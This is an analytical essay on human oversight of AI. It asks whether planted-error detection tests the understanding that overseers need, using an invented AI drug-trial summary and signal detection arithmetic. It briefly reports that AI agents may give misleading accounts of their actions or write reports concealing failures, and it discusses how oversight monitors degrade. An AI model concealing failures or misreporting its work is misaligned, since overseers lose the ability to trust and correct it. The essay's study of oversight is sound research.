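# Is Catching Errors the Right Test of Human Understanding for AI Oversight?

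## The question and the terms it depends on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's work to reduce harm, and have the power to stop or correct it. Sometimes the work is a score for a job applicant or a mark on a brain scan, which an experienced person can compare with the case itself. Increasingly, it is a long program, data analysis, mathematical proof, or explanation of one of these, which the overseer did not write and has to judge by reading.

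People disagree about what such a reader has to understand. Some think that, for safety, the understanding that counts is the ability to catch mistakes. If so, the way to test overseers is to slip a mistake into the material and see whether they notice. This view is appealing because an overseer who lets a harmful mistake through has failed at the job, however well she can talk about the subject. But it combines several claims, some much stronger than others, and they are hard to tell apart until the terms are defined.

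### Approval and the feeling of understanding

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, points out that someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve or reject it. A rule that requires only a yes or a no therefore creates a checkpoint without requiring understanding, which is a reason to test understanding separately. The paper's example is the coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs over many steps. Several such agents ask a person to allow a command when that person has no realistic way to work out the consequences in the time available.

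The volume of work adds to the problem. Most of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what coding agents produce. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) introduces the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, modify and maintain it safely. Teams often take on this debt knowingly, putting off understanding the code because it runs. With a written proof there may be nothing to run, and *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, argues that deciding whether a proof step is valid or merely plausible takes roughly as much competence as doing the work, and often more.

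Asking reviewers whether they understand is not a reliable test, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Psychologists speak of an illusion of explanatory depth, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* defines as the belief that one can explain something in more depth than one actually can. Its example is a person who is surprised at how hard it is to explain how a toilet works. The same essay raises the worry that search engines and AI feed the illusion, because people count whatever they could quickly look up as something they know.

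Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised the standard way to measure the illusion, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rate on a seven-point scale how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, rate themselves again, answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and give a final rating. The drop from the early ratings to the later ones measures the illusion. Something similar holds for understanding an AI system. In the experiment behind *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants' reported understanding was largely separate from what they could demonstrate. A useful test therefore has to make readers demonstrate their understanding.

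### An AI summary of a drug trial

The following case is invented. A hospital committee has to decide whether to stock a new drug for preventing heart attacks. In the trial, researchers assigned 400 patients to the drug and 200 to placebo. Over a year, 60 people on the drug had a heart attack (15%), compared with 50 on placebo (25%).

An AI system writes a one-page summary for the committee and swaps the sizes of the two groups, so the page shows 200 people on the drug and 400 on placebo. The rest is correct, including the numbers of heart attacks, the percentages, the statement that patients were assigned two to one, and the conclusion that the drug works.

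The conclusion is still right, but the slip matters if someone copies the figures into an analysis that pools several trials. She would enter 60 heart attacks among 200 people on the drug (30%) and 50 among 400 on placebo (12.5%), so a drug that cut the risk by two fifths would appear to have more than doubled it.

Real mistakes in AI summaries are often vaguer than this. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on how people use AI, mentions that language models tend to overgeneralise from their sources and that their summaries often omit critical details. The swap is convenient for defining terms because nobody can dispute which group had 400 people, whereas readers can disagree about whether a summary overgeneralises.

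### What the terms cover

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it, with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a committee member who can send the summary back is an overseer, but a colleague who reads it out of curiosity is not. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 seminar, say effectiveness depends on four things: epistemic access (being in a position to know what is going on), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Noticing the swap belongs to epistemic access, and it doesn't reduce harm if the member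 who notices it says nothing.

Understanding a subject, as the term is used here, means having a set of abilities. Someone who understands the trial can explain why 60 heart attacks in one group are a better result than 50 in the other. She can say roughly how many heart attacks to expect in each group if the groups had been equal, and she can use what she has learned to read another trial with three groups and a different disease. Understanding comes in degrees, and it differs from knowing that something is true. A member who hears from a trusted colleague that the drug works may well know that it works. According to *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), knowledge can come from testimony, but understanding requires a person's own grasp.

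What a person understands also matters. Someone can understand the trial without understanding the AI system that summarised it, and vice versa. For the committee, understanding the trial matters more.

Error detection means noticing that a particular output is wrong, whether or not one can explain or correct it. Finding the cause is diagnosis, and correcting the output is repair. Gaube and colleagues use error detection a little more broadly, to include deciding whether to override the system, and treat it as only one of three ways oversight can reduce harm. The second is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The third and most demanding is synergy, where people rely on the system when it is right and step in when it is wrong, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker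 (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, so an overseer looking for unfairness needs to choose a standard of fairness before she can find any.

A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into a text, program or explanation to see whether a reader notices it. If the hospital's quality officer had swapped the group sizes on purpose to test the committee, the swap would have been a planted error. We can measure a reader's performance by the detection rate, which is the share of errors the reader notices, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the reader wrongly flags.

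Both are needed, as a little arithmetic shows. Give two readers the same hundred summaries, forty with a planted error and sixty without. A sparing reader flags 30 of the faulty ones and 15 of the sound ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. A suspicious reader flags 38 of the faulty ones and 36 of the sound ones, which gives 95% and 60%. On detection alone the suspicious reader looks far better. Langer and colleagues propose to analyse such cases with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells errors from non-errors) from response bias (how readily the person reports one). The usual index of sensitivity is

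d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The sparing reader gets 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35, and the suspicious reader gets 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. They are almost equally good at telling sound summaries from faulty ones. One of them just complains more.

A test therefore needs sound items among the faulty ones. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports testing an AI research pipeline's checks, which AI models carry out, on both 65 planted defects in code and 69 changes with no planted defect.

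The last term is vigilance, which here means actively checking what one reads instead of taking it as given. Psychologists also use the word for sustaining attention over a long watch, as air traffic controllers must. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, and so as compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians don't fear the strangers around them but still watch where they are heading. They also point out that one can understand a message without accepting it. The danger for an overseer is that she fully understands a message and accepts it without checking.

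### Four readers

Four members of the committee read the summary.

The statistician notices that the summary describes a "two to one" split in favour of the drug but lists 200 people for the drug and 400 for the placebo. She also sees that 60 heart attacks among 200 people would mean the drug did worse than placebo, which contradicts the summary's conclusion. She realises that the group sizes have been swapped and knows to switch them back.

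The cardiologist understands the trial as well as she does and could explain every line of it. But this is the eleventh document he has read this afternoon, its conclusion matches what he expected, and he overlooks the group sizes.

The accountant could not explain why a trial has a placebo group. She checks the figures in any document she is given, so she flags a line that gives 60 as 15% of 200. She cannot tell whether the count, the group size or the percentage is wrong, or whether the error matters.

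The chair neither follows the trial nor notices anything, and signs.

The accountant found a surface sign, meaning a cue to an error that a reader can see without understanding the content. The cue was there by luck. Suppose the AI system had also recalculated the percentages from the swapped sizes, so that the page showed 30% on the drug and 12.5% on placebo and concluded that the drug does harm. The figures would then all agree, and the accountant would pass the page. The statistician could still catch the error from the line about two-to-one assignment. This second version is close to what researchers call a silent defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which participants work with a coding agent, uses the term for a fault that the supplied checks do not expose. A participant can find it only by inspecting the code carefully, reasoning about what it should do or running further targeted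 tests.

### Three versions of the claim

The necessity claim is that someone who cannot catch errors cannot oversee, whatever else she understands. Whether this excludes the cardiologist who missed the swap depends on whether "cannot" refers to capacity or performance. If it refers to capacity, he probably passes, since he could have caught the swap with a fresh mind and ten minutes, and his miss was a failure of vigilance. If it refers to performance, he fails. People who hold the claim will say he should, since his understanding did the patients no good that afternoon, and that seems right about the afternoon. But everybody who has ever missed an error would also fail, so the claim needs a threshold that specifies how many misses, of what kind, and under what conditions.

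His case also challenges it in another way. Some of what he can do for the hospital doesn't involve finding errors in a text, such as asking whether its patients resemble those in the trial or taking over when the AI system breaks down. The committee as a whole caught the error. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations may distribute oversight among several people, so necessity could be true of the committee and false of any given member.

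The *sufficiency* claim is that someone who can catch errors needs no further understanding. The accountant's case counts against it. She caught the error, but she would have missed the version with recalculated percentages, and even in the version she caught, somebody else had to work out what was wrong. A defender can reply that she could only catch errors that show on the surface, which isn't the ability the claim is about, and that anyone who could also catch silent errors would have to understand the trial. This is a good reply, but it means sufficiency is no longer a reason to do without understanding, because the required ability brings understanding with it and no short test could show that a person has it.

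*Measurement.* A planted-error score is the best single measure of the understanding that oversight needs. This can be true even if both of the other claims are false, because a measure can be wrong about particular people and still beat its rivals. The cardiologist and the accountant both count against it, he because his score is too low for what he understands and she because hers is too high. How much they count depends on how common such readers are, and that is a matter for experiment. (The claim also needs understanding and detection to be distinct. Some researchers list judging whether an output is adequate among the abilities that make up understanding, and on that definition part of the claim is true by stipulation.)

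The chair currently poses no problem for any of the three versions, because he fails the test and nobody wants him as an overseer. But he would pose one for this version if he learned that some summaries contained planted errors and decided to send back every summary he received. His detection rate would then be 100%, and a score that ignores false alarms would rank him level with the statistician, or above her if she missed an error.

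Catching errors competes with other tests of understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists what researchers test when they want to know whether an explanation of an AI system has worked: whether people predict what the system will do, detect its errors, make more accurate decisions, and rely on it to the right degree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes examining people more directly. Auditors would choose a piece of an AI developer's work, call in the staff responsible for it, and check that each key aspect is understood by at least one of them. The staff could not use AI during the review. The cardiologist would do well in this audit, while the accountant would do badly. The statistician would pass both the audit and a test of catching errors, so results from people like her cannot show which test is better.

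Even a well-built planted-error test has a sampling problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), on checking software that AI agents write, cautions that deliberately seeded faults approximate real defects but may not represent the faults in agents' code. Similarly, a quality officer who plants only swapped numbers will learn little about whether the committee's members would notice when an AI summary leaves out the side effects.

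## The argument that overseers need to catch mistakes

One can put the case for testing overseers with planted errors as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight exists to reduce risk.
2. An overseer reduces risk only by changing what would otherwise happen.
3. Every such change begins with noticing that something is wrong.
4. So understanding that does not make an overseer better at noticing adds nothing to safety.

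The premises imply that overseers need to catch mistakes, since an overseer who notices nothing changes nothing and so reduces no risk. The conclusion goes further. If it is right, the cardiologist's knowledge of heart trials helps the hospital only when it leads him to catch a wrong number, and there is little point in testing him on anything else.

### Who holds it, and how far they go

The premise about noticing also appears outside AI research. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, calls detecting discrimination "a necessary first step in countering it" and analyses it with signal detection theory. Langer and colleagues, who apply the same theory to AI, argue that reliably detecting errors is crucial for effective oversight. Their claim is about necessity, so overseers may need other things as well.

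*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes a narrower job, in which a person confirms or rejects a decision that the AI system presents. The paper studies this with people who validate information that an AI system has extracted. If the organisation only wants a yes or no from its overseer, her work is almost entirely noticing mistakes, and the argument's conclusion is nearly true for her.

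The four conditions from the 2025 seminar (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions) had appeared a year earlier in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Sterz and colleagues take risk mitigation as the main objective of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to a degree that suits the context. They accept the first two premises almost as they stand. But their epistemic access requires more than noticing, because the overseer has to know both that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. That can involve knowing what the system is doing, how she can influence it, what the results would be, and which of them would be best.

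Much of this is understanding in the sense of the ability to predict what would change if something were different. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the objective. They hold an overseer morally responsible for mitigating the risk if she has the power, knowledge and self-control, and they consider her effective if she also has fitting intentions. On this account, a committee member who sees that a figure is wrong but has no idea what to do about it is not effective, and she may not be fully responsible for the outcome.

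Gaube and colleagues define oversight in terms of two activities, monitoring and intervention, which they arrange in a loop. Overseers watch the system, compare the risks they see with the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, and then watch the effects of any action they take. Lisanne Bainbridge made the same division in 1983, when she wrote that automation leaves the operator two kinds of task, to monitor or to take over (quoted in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*).

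In Gaube and colleagues' framework, monitoring is a signal detection task in which people collect cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she must also be able to act, which covers her authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with others. Finally, a suitable action must exist and be workable in the circumstances. Noticing in the strict sense is one of these five preconditions. Gaube and colleagues would agree that an intervention usually starts with noticing, but nothing in their framework implies that understanding plays no part in the other four.

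### Reducing risk and making a difference

People want humans in the loop for many reasons. For a workshop, the research consortium AlgoSoc used a list of eight roles from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. One is correcting errors and bias. The others include giving reasons for decisions, treating the people affected with dignity, being accountable, signalling that some regulatory work has taken place, slowing the system down in useful ways, and preserving jobs. Sterz and colleagues also say that one could define effectiveness by other objectives, such as accuracy or human autonomy.

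This is not much of an objection. The argument concerns safety, so its proponents can agree that dignity and jobs matter but leave them to a different test. But some items on the list, such as slowing down, reduce risk even if the overseer notices nothing. Suppose a faulty system issues 100 summaries a day and somebody downstream discovers the fault after three days, when 300 are in circulation. If waiting for a signature on each summary had halved the pace, there would be only 150, and the delay alone would have halved the damage. Accountability might work similarly, if the staff who prepare the summaries check them more carefully because they know that the statistician will read them.

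The premise that an overseer must change what would otherwise happen looks like a truism, and it is useful mainly for ruling out overseers who have no real influence. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that disregards the person's input by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in EDPS (2025) that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

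An overseer can make things worse, and Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human oversight itself introduced inaccuracies and biases. How much an overseer helps also depends on who else is checking. Suppose two readers each catch 60% of errors. If they catch the same ones, the second reader adds nothing. If their catches are independent, together they catch 84%, because 40% of 40% slips past both. If the second reader catches every error the first misses, together they catch them all. The individual scores are the same in all three cases, so a planted-error test that scores people one at a time doesn't measure how much each person adds. A reader with a mediocre score may be the one to keep if she understands a part of the subject that nobody else does.

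### Whether every change begins with noticing

Most of the disagreement is about whether overseers need to catch mistakes. Before an AI system has produced anything, somebody decides what it is for, what it may do without permission and which results would be unacceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose written limits on what an agent may do without approval, and a rule that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A manager who bars an agent from deleting files may prevent a mistaken deletion without having to catch one.

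Preventing errors in research data may be a better strategy than catching them. *Opening the black box of article retractions* examines mistakes in data management and finds that inattention was the most frequently reported cause. Because people can't simply increase their attention, the paper recommends safeguards that work even when the analyst is not paying attention. It makes a comparison with aviation, where passengers would be outraged if their safety depended on how alert the pilot was.

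A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that prevention also depends on someone having noticed an error earlier. For example, someone might bar agents from deleting files because an agent once deleted some and a person found out. *Safety management in times of crisis*, on German intensive care units during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes the handling of medical errors as a cycle in which prevention starts with detection. Staff identify an error, document it, discuss it within the team and work out how to keep it from happening again. The layers in the framework of Gaube and colleagues fit the same pattern. A radiologist corrects a wrong report and passes the pattern on, a clinical safety officer reviews the cases that accumulate, and a committee restricts the AI system to certain groups of patients or the developers retrain it. This prevents errors in reports the radiologist will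 never read.

The reply is right about a lot of prevention, perhaps most of it, but it weakens the argument somewhat. The person who notices an error and the person who prevents the next one may be different people at different times, and the second needs to know why the error happened. If the hospital learns that an AI summary swapped two group sizes and responds by checking group sizes, it guards against only that kind of slip. Someone who works out that the system mixes up which column belongs to which group can also protect the figures for side effects and drop-outs. Both responses start from noticing the same error, so the second must be better for some other reason.

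People can also foresee errors they have never encountered. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that checks an AI system's outputs for unfairness. At a minimum, the monitor makes users realise that something needs their attention. At best, users with some experience of it may be able to predict where the system will produce unfair outputs. Those predictions are based on earlier flags, which fits the defender's argument. Still, a statistician could look at a trial with unequal groups, think that a summariser might mix them up, and require it to copy the sizes directly from the trial's protocol, without ever having seen a swap.

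The defender can fairly say that the statistician did notice something wrong, namely a weakness in the procedure. But if noticing that something is wrong includes foreseeing a fault that hasn't occurred, almost any reason for taking a precaution counts as noticing. The premise is then nearly always true, but it no longer supports the test, because planting errors in finished pages tests only the ability to spot a mistake that is already there. If noticing means only spotting existing mistakes, the premise does support the test, but it is false of some of the most useful things overseers do.

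Another reply is that prevention is not oversight. Sterz and colleagues partly support this. They exclude engineering decisions and the monitoring of a system's performance from oversight proper, even when the same person does them, but they count adjusting a system's parameters to improve results as a way of exercising oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat retraining and redesign as a layer of oversight. The disagreement is largely about words, since patients are equally safe under either definition. But if a hospital has one person for both jobs, testing her only on the part called "oversight" would miss much of what makes her valuable.

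The simplest counterexample is handover, where a person takes over from a failing system. If the system stops and sounds an alarm, nobody has to notice anything subtle, and avoiding harm depends on whether she can do the work herself. Since the alarm detects the failure, what she contributes is her understanding of the work.

### After the error is noticed

Even if all three premises are true on whatever reading the defender likes, the conclusion doesn't follow. Nearly every fire rescue begins with somebody noticing a fire, but it would be odd to infer that training firefighters adds nothing to safety. The argument also needs the premise that understanding doesn't help once the overseer has noticed the error. The accountant's case is a reason to doubt that premise, because the accountant flagged a line that gave 60 as 15% of 200 but couldn't tell which figure was wrong.

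A small sum makes the point clearer. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study. Let N be the number of outputs, p the share that contain an error, h the detection rate and r the repair rate, meaning the share of noticed errors that somebody actually puts right. Then

remaining errors = N·p·(1 − h·r).

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 2% contain an error, which makes 20 errors. If the overseer detects 40% of the errors and corrects 50% of those detected, they notice 8 and correct 4, so 16 remain. The table compares this case with three possible improvements.

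| | Errors made | Noticed | Put right | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Detection doubled to 80% | 20 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Repair doubled to 100% | 20 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Error rate halved to 1% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Doubling detection (h) has exactly the same benefit as doubling repair (r), because h and r enter the formula only as a product. The defender is right that repair is worthless if nobody notices anything, since all 20 errors remain when h is zero, whatever r is. But all 20 also remain when r is zero. An error has to be noticed before it can be repaired, but that order doesn't give detection any extra weight in the result.

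Because the two rates are multiplied, raising the lower one helps more. The argument is therefore nearly right for an overseer who notices few errors but repairs almost all of those she notices. She should be trained to notice more, and a test of noticing comes close to measuring what she contributes. This situation may be common. When an AI system can rewrite any passage that a reader flags, a vague complaint might be enough to get the error fixed, and r could be high even if the reader understands little. A member of the hospital committee who asks for the summary again, with the figures checked against the paper, may well get a correct page back, but someone still has to confirm that it is correct.

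Repair also depends on more than understanding, which weakens the case for attributing every gain in r to understanding. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after each override may let an output stand if they think they could not justify changing it. The wrong assumptions EDPS discusses include that human operators know what to do, are able to do it and will have fitting intentions.

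One preregistered experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, shows how much the stated source of an error can matter. Education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some of them that the score came from a human and others that it came from an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from an objective rating under the AI label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. In the harsh case, beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the effect. The work and the wrong scores were identical under both labels, so knowledge of the subject can't explain the gap. The experiment is of limited use for the sum because its measure combines h and r. A mark that stays too low could come from an expert who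 didn't see the problem, or from one who saw it and corrected only halfway.

**False alarms.** The sum so far leaves them out. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the overseer flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs along with the 8 real errors. Only one flag in seven is real, and someone has to work out which. If she "corrects" a correct output, she creates an error that wasn't there before. Write f for the false alarm rate and s for the share of false alarms that she spoils in this way, and the formula becomes

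remaining errors = N·p·(1 − h·r) + N·(1 − p)·f·s.

At the starting point, that is 16 + 49·s. If she spoils one false alarm in twelve, she adds about as many errors as she removes, so the hospital would do about equally well without her.

This also limits the gain from telling people to be more suspicious. The starting detection rate of 40% and false alarm rate of 5% correspond to a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.39. A reader who doubles her detection rate to 80% only by lowering her threshold ends up with a false alarm rate of about 29%. She now flags some 285 correct outputs along with 16 real errors. Without false alarms she would be ahead by 4 errors, but she loses that lead if she spoils even one in sixty of the correct outputs she flags. Recognizing when a flagged output is correct therefore matters a great deal, and that seems to require either understanding the content or having a reliable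 outside check.

In the table, halving the error rate, p, does more than doubling either h or r. The table may overstate this benefit, because h and r may fall along with p. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its human supervisor is to notice critical information and to be able to intervene effectively. If this is right, more than 8 errors would remain after halving the error rate. But even if the overseer stopped noticing errors altogether, 10 would remain, which is still fewer than the 12 that remain after doubling detection.

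On these numbers, someone who understands the system well enough to prevent half its errors reduces harm more than an overseer who becomes twice as good at catching them. This holds only if errors are equally harmful. If the errors that remain in a very reliable system are the strange and serious ones, an overseer who has stopped noticing errors could let through far more harm than this calculation suggests.

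### Errors that do not show in the output

AI agents act on files, accounts and other systems as they go, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's errors "cannot be reliably caught by reviewing outputs alone". Testing before deployment isn't enough either, because nobody can list in advance everything that a flexible agent might do, and testing long sequences of steps costs more than most organisations can afford. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is running.

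The hospital's AI system might write a flawless page on the drug trial but overwrite last year's safety review of the same drug when it files the page in a database. The statistician could not find that error by reading the page. If half of the 20 errors leave no trace in the output, a reader who catches 40% of the visible ones catches only 20% overall. With a repair rate of 50%, 18 errors remain, instead of the 16 that would remain if all of them were visible. Even a perfect reader could catch only half of the errors.

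Watching the agent at work is also difficult. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents producing reasoning text, plans and tool calls faster than a user can review them. An agent may give a misleading account of why it did something, or write a report that conceals a failure. The user, who also has her own task to finish, has to approve step after step until she stops paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up by saying that oversight degrades the overseer, since people who supervise automation for long periods lose the skills and awareness that supervision needs.

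Their position paper draws on earlier studies and does not test the claim about output review, and they describe some of the evidence on lost skills as initial. They also reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. Another objection is that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem. They answer that these help, but that reading an explanation critically takes the same mental capacities that heavy use of AI wears down. This second answer seems weaker to the extent that a good tool can check things without relying on the reader's judgement, and they themselves recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement.

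Mitchell and her colleagues weaken the argument about noticing less than they may appear to. They do not dispute the premise that a person who supervises an agent while it runs has to notice when something is going wrong, but they change what the overseer has to look at. They undermine tests that plant mistakes in finished texts and treat the score as a measure of fitness to oversee agents. They still propose planting errors in an agent's output, which they call "canaries". A miss counts as evidence that the overseer's judgement is flagging, and the organisation can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. The planted errors therefore serve mainly to monitor how alert the overseer still is, rather than to find out what the overseer understands.

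Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop that could make h drift over time. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, such as approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training on those approvals may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If this occurs, a reader's detection rate could fall from year to year even though her understanding of the subject had not changed, and an organisation could detect the decline only by planting errors like the ones that now get through.

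## Noticing mistakes in philosophical accounts of understanding

A reader's detection rate can fall without any change in her understanding only if noticing mistakes is at least partly separate from understanding. Philosophers' accounts of understanding allow for several relations between the two. Noticing mistakes could be one of the abilities that make up understanding, in which case a planted-error test directly tests part of understanding. It could be something that understanding tends to produce, in which case tiredness or misplaced trust can lower the score of a person who understands the subject. Or it could be a separate skill that people have or lack regardless of what they understand.

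### Two lists of abilities

Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to help people understand AI systems. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe this understanding in terms of what a person can do. They think a useful account has to draw on research from the disciplines involved, cover the different kinds of understanding that different people need, allow understanding to be measured, and show how it contributes to goals such as fairness or human oversight. The need for measurement favours an account based on abilities, because an experimenter can observe whether someone predicts an output correctly but can't observe their mental model.

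They sort the abilities into six clusters and rank the clusters by how demanding they tend to be. The table lists the easiest first. Intervening and explaining share a level. The hospital examples are not theirs.

| Ability | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output refers to | Reads "15%" as the share of patients on the drug who had a heart attack |
| Assessing | Judge when an output is inadequate, unreasonable or too likely to be so | Sees that the group sizes can't be right |
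| Predicting | Anticipate roughly what the system will output | Expects the summary to leave out side effects |
| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | Makes the system copy group sizes from the protocol |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output, or how the system works | Traces the swap to a misread column |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and how they work together | Draws up a summariser that meets the hospital's standards |

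Assessing is very close to noticing mistakes, so on this account noticing mistakes is a fairly basic part of understanding. But Speith and colleagues also relate assessing to "evaluating", the second-highest of six levels in the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks what students can do with what they have learned. The two rankings probably differ because people have different errors in mind. Anyone can see that a system has failed when it labels a photograph of a person as a gorilla, but judging whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly may require information about how it reaches its results. An examiner can therefore learn little from a high score on planted errors until she knows how hard the errors were.

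Speith and colleagues add that people can have some of these abilities without others. Someone can notice that an output is bad without having been able to predict it. Someone who can explain how a system works may still be unable to judge its output if she lacks knowledge of the domain. The engineer who built the hospital's summariser, for example, may know everything about the software and nothing about drug trials. Assessing an output therefore differs from the abilities ranked above it, which depend mostly on knowing the system. The statistician caught the swapped group sizes because she knows about trials, and she may have no idea how the AI system works.

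Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2015) is about understanding why something is so, such as why fewer patients on the drug had heart attacks. On her view, this takes more than a correct belief about the reason. A person has to grasp how the reason and the fact are connected, well enough to use that connection. The abilities she lists include following someone's explanation, explaining the matter in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases.

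Recognising a false explanation is not on Hills's list, but the abilities on the list provide much of what is needed to do it. Suppose a summary claimed that the drug group did better only because it was larger. A committee member who can reason about similar cases would ask what should happen in a trial with equal groups. She would see that group size affects how many heart attacks to expect, but not the share of patients who have one. On Hills's account, noticing the mistake seems to be a result of understanding.

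Other philosophers have proposed abilities closer to noticing mistakes. Speith and colleagues mention Kareem Khalifa's suggestion that understanding involves evaluating competing explanations. But this still differs from what an overseer does, because someone comparing two explanations knows that at least one is defective, or at any rate worse than the other. The committee sees only one summary, with no alternative to prompt it to look for a mistake.

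### Understanding that does not show, and ability without understanding

A standard objection to defining understanding by abilities is that a person may understand something and be unable to show it. For instance, explaining normally takes language, but someone who loses the power of speech doesn't stop understanding. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a similar objection to ability-based accounts of interpretability, saying that the abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what it consists in.

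Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful concept, which need not capture everything about understanding, and that people need the ability itself when the stakes are high. This reply may justify failing the cardiologist for missing the swap, but it doesn't justify concluding that he didn't understand the trial.

The opposite worry is that people can appear to have an ability without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting isn't explaining, and that careful testers can expose it by asking people to reformulate the explanation or predict what happens in a range of altered cases. A planted-error test needs the same precaution, which is another reason to plant several kinds of errors.

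Krishnan also doubts that understanding deserves so much attention. If the goal is a fair system, she thinks, researchers should aim at fairness directly, without studying the psychology of understanding. People who want to test overseers only with planted errors take a similar approach to safety. Speith and colleagues reply that the same few abilities serve many goals, and that an independent account of understanding lets researchers ask how understanding contributes to each. That seems a good reason to keep the concept, but a weaker reason to test every overseer on all six abilities, because some may contribute nothing to a particular overseer's job.

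### Comprehending a message and accepting it

The best support for treating error detection as a separate skill comes from Sperber and colleagues. On their theory, a message sets off two processes in the listener, working out what it means and assessing whether to believe it. Comprehension involves some trust, because the listener interprets the speaker as if she were going to accept what he says. But the trust is tentative, and she ends up believing him only if her vigilance gives her no reason to doubt him.

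"Comprehension" here means grasping what someone tells you, which is much less demanding than the abilities Hills lists. The committee's chair could comprehend the sentence "the drug reduces heart attacks" without understanding the trial at all. So the distinction between comprehending and accepting doesn't by itself prove that a person can understand a subject deeply and still miss errors about it.

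Vigilance can concern the source of a message or its content. A good source has to be both competent and well-meaning, and people often settle for a general impression of this because judging each informant topic by topic is hard work. Vigilance about content means checking whether the message fits what one already believes. Nobody can check a message against everything she knows, but Sperber and colleagues claim that a listener doesn't need to make a special effort to select what to check it against. To see the point of a message, she already has to recall related beliefs and draw inferences from them, which can reveal contradictions. In their example, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You also know that becoming a doctor takes many years, so you have to either doubt Lucy or revise one of your beliefs.

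When a message conflicts with a listener's belief, she rejects the message if she thinks little of the source. If the source has authority and she doesn't hold her belief very firmly, she changes her belief. If she is confident in both the source and her belief, she usually has to think consciously about which to give up.

Sperber and colleagues support the theory partly by reinterpreting an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, and Gilbert concluded that people believe first and examine later. But participants could infer nothing of interest from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would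 matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

This suggests that people check what seems to matter, but it is limited support for a broad theory. Sperber and colleagues say they aim to connect ideas from many fields rather than argue for each in detail. Their theory is also about people talking to each other, where the main danger is deception. A swapped column in an AI summary usually isn't a lie, so readers can't rely on their sense of a speaker's motives to spot it.

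### From understanding to a caught mistake

These accounts can be combined into an explanation of how understanding leads to a caught error:

1. Understanding lets a reader predict what should be true.
2. Comparing the prediction with the AI system's claim exposes an error.
3. The comparison happens only if the reader makes it.

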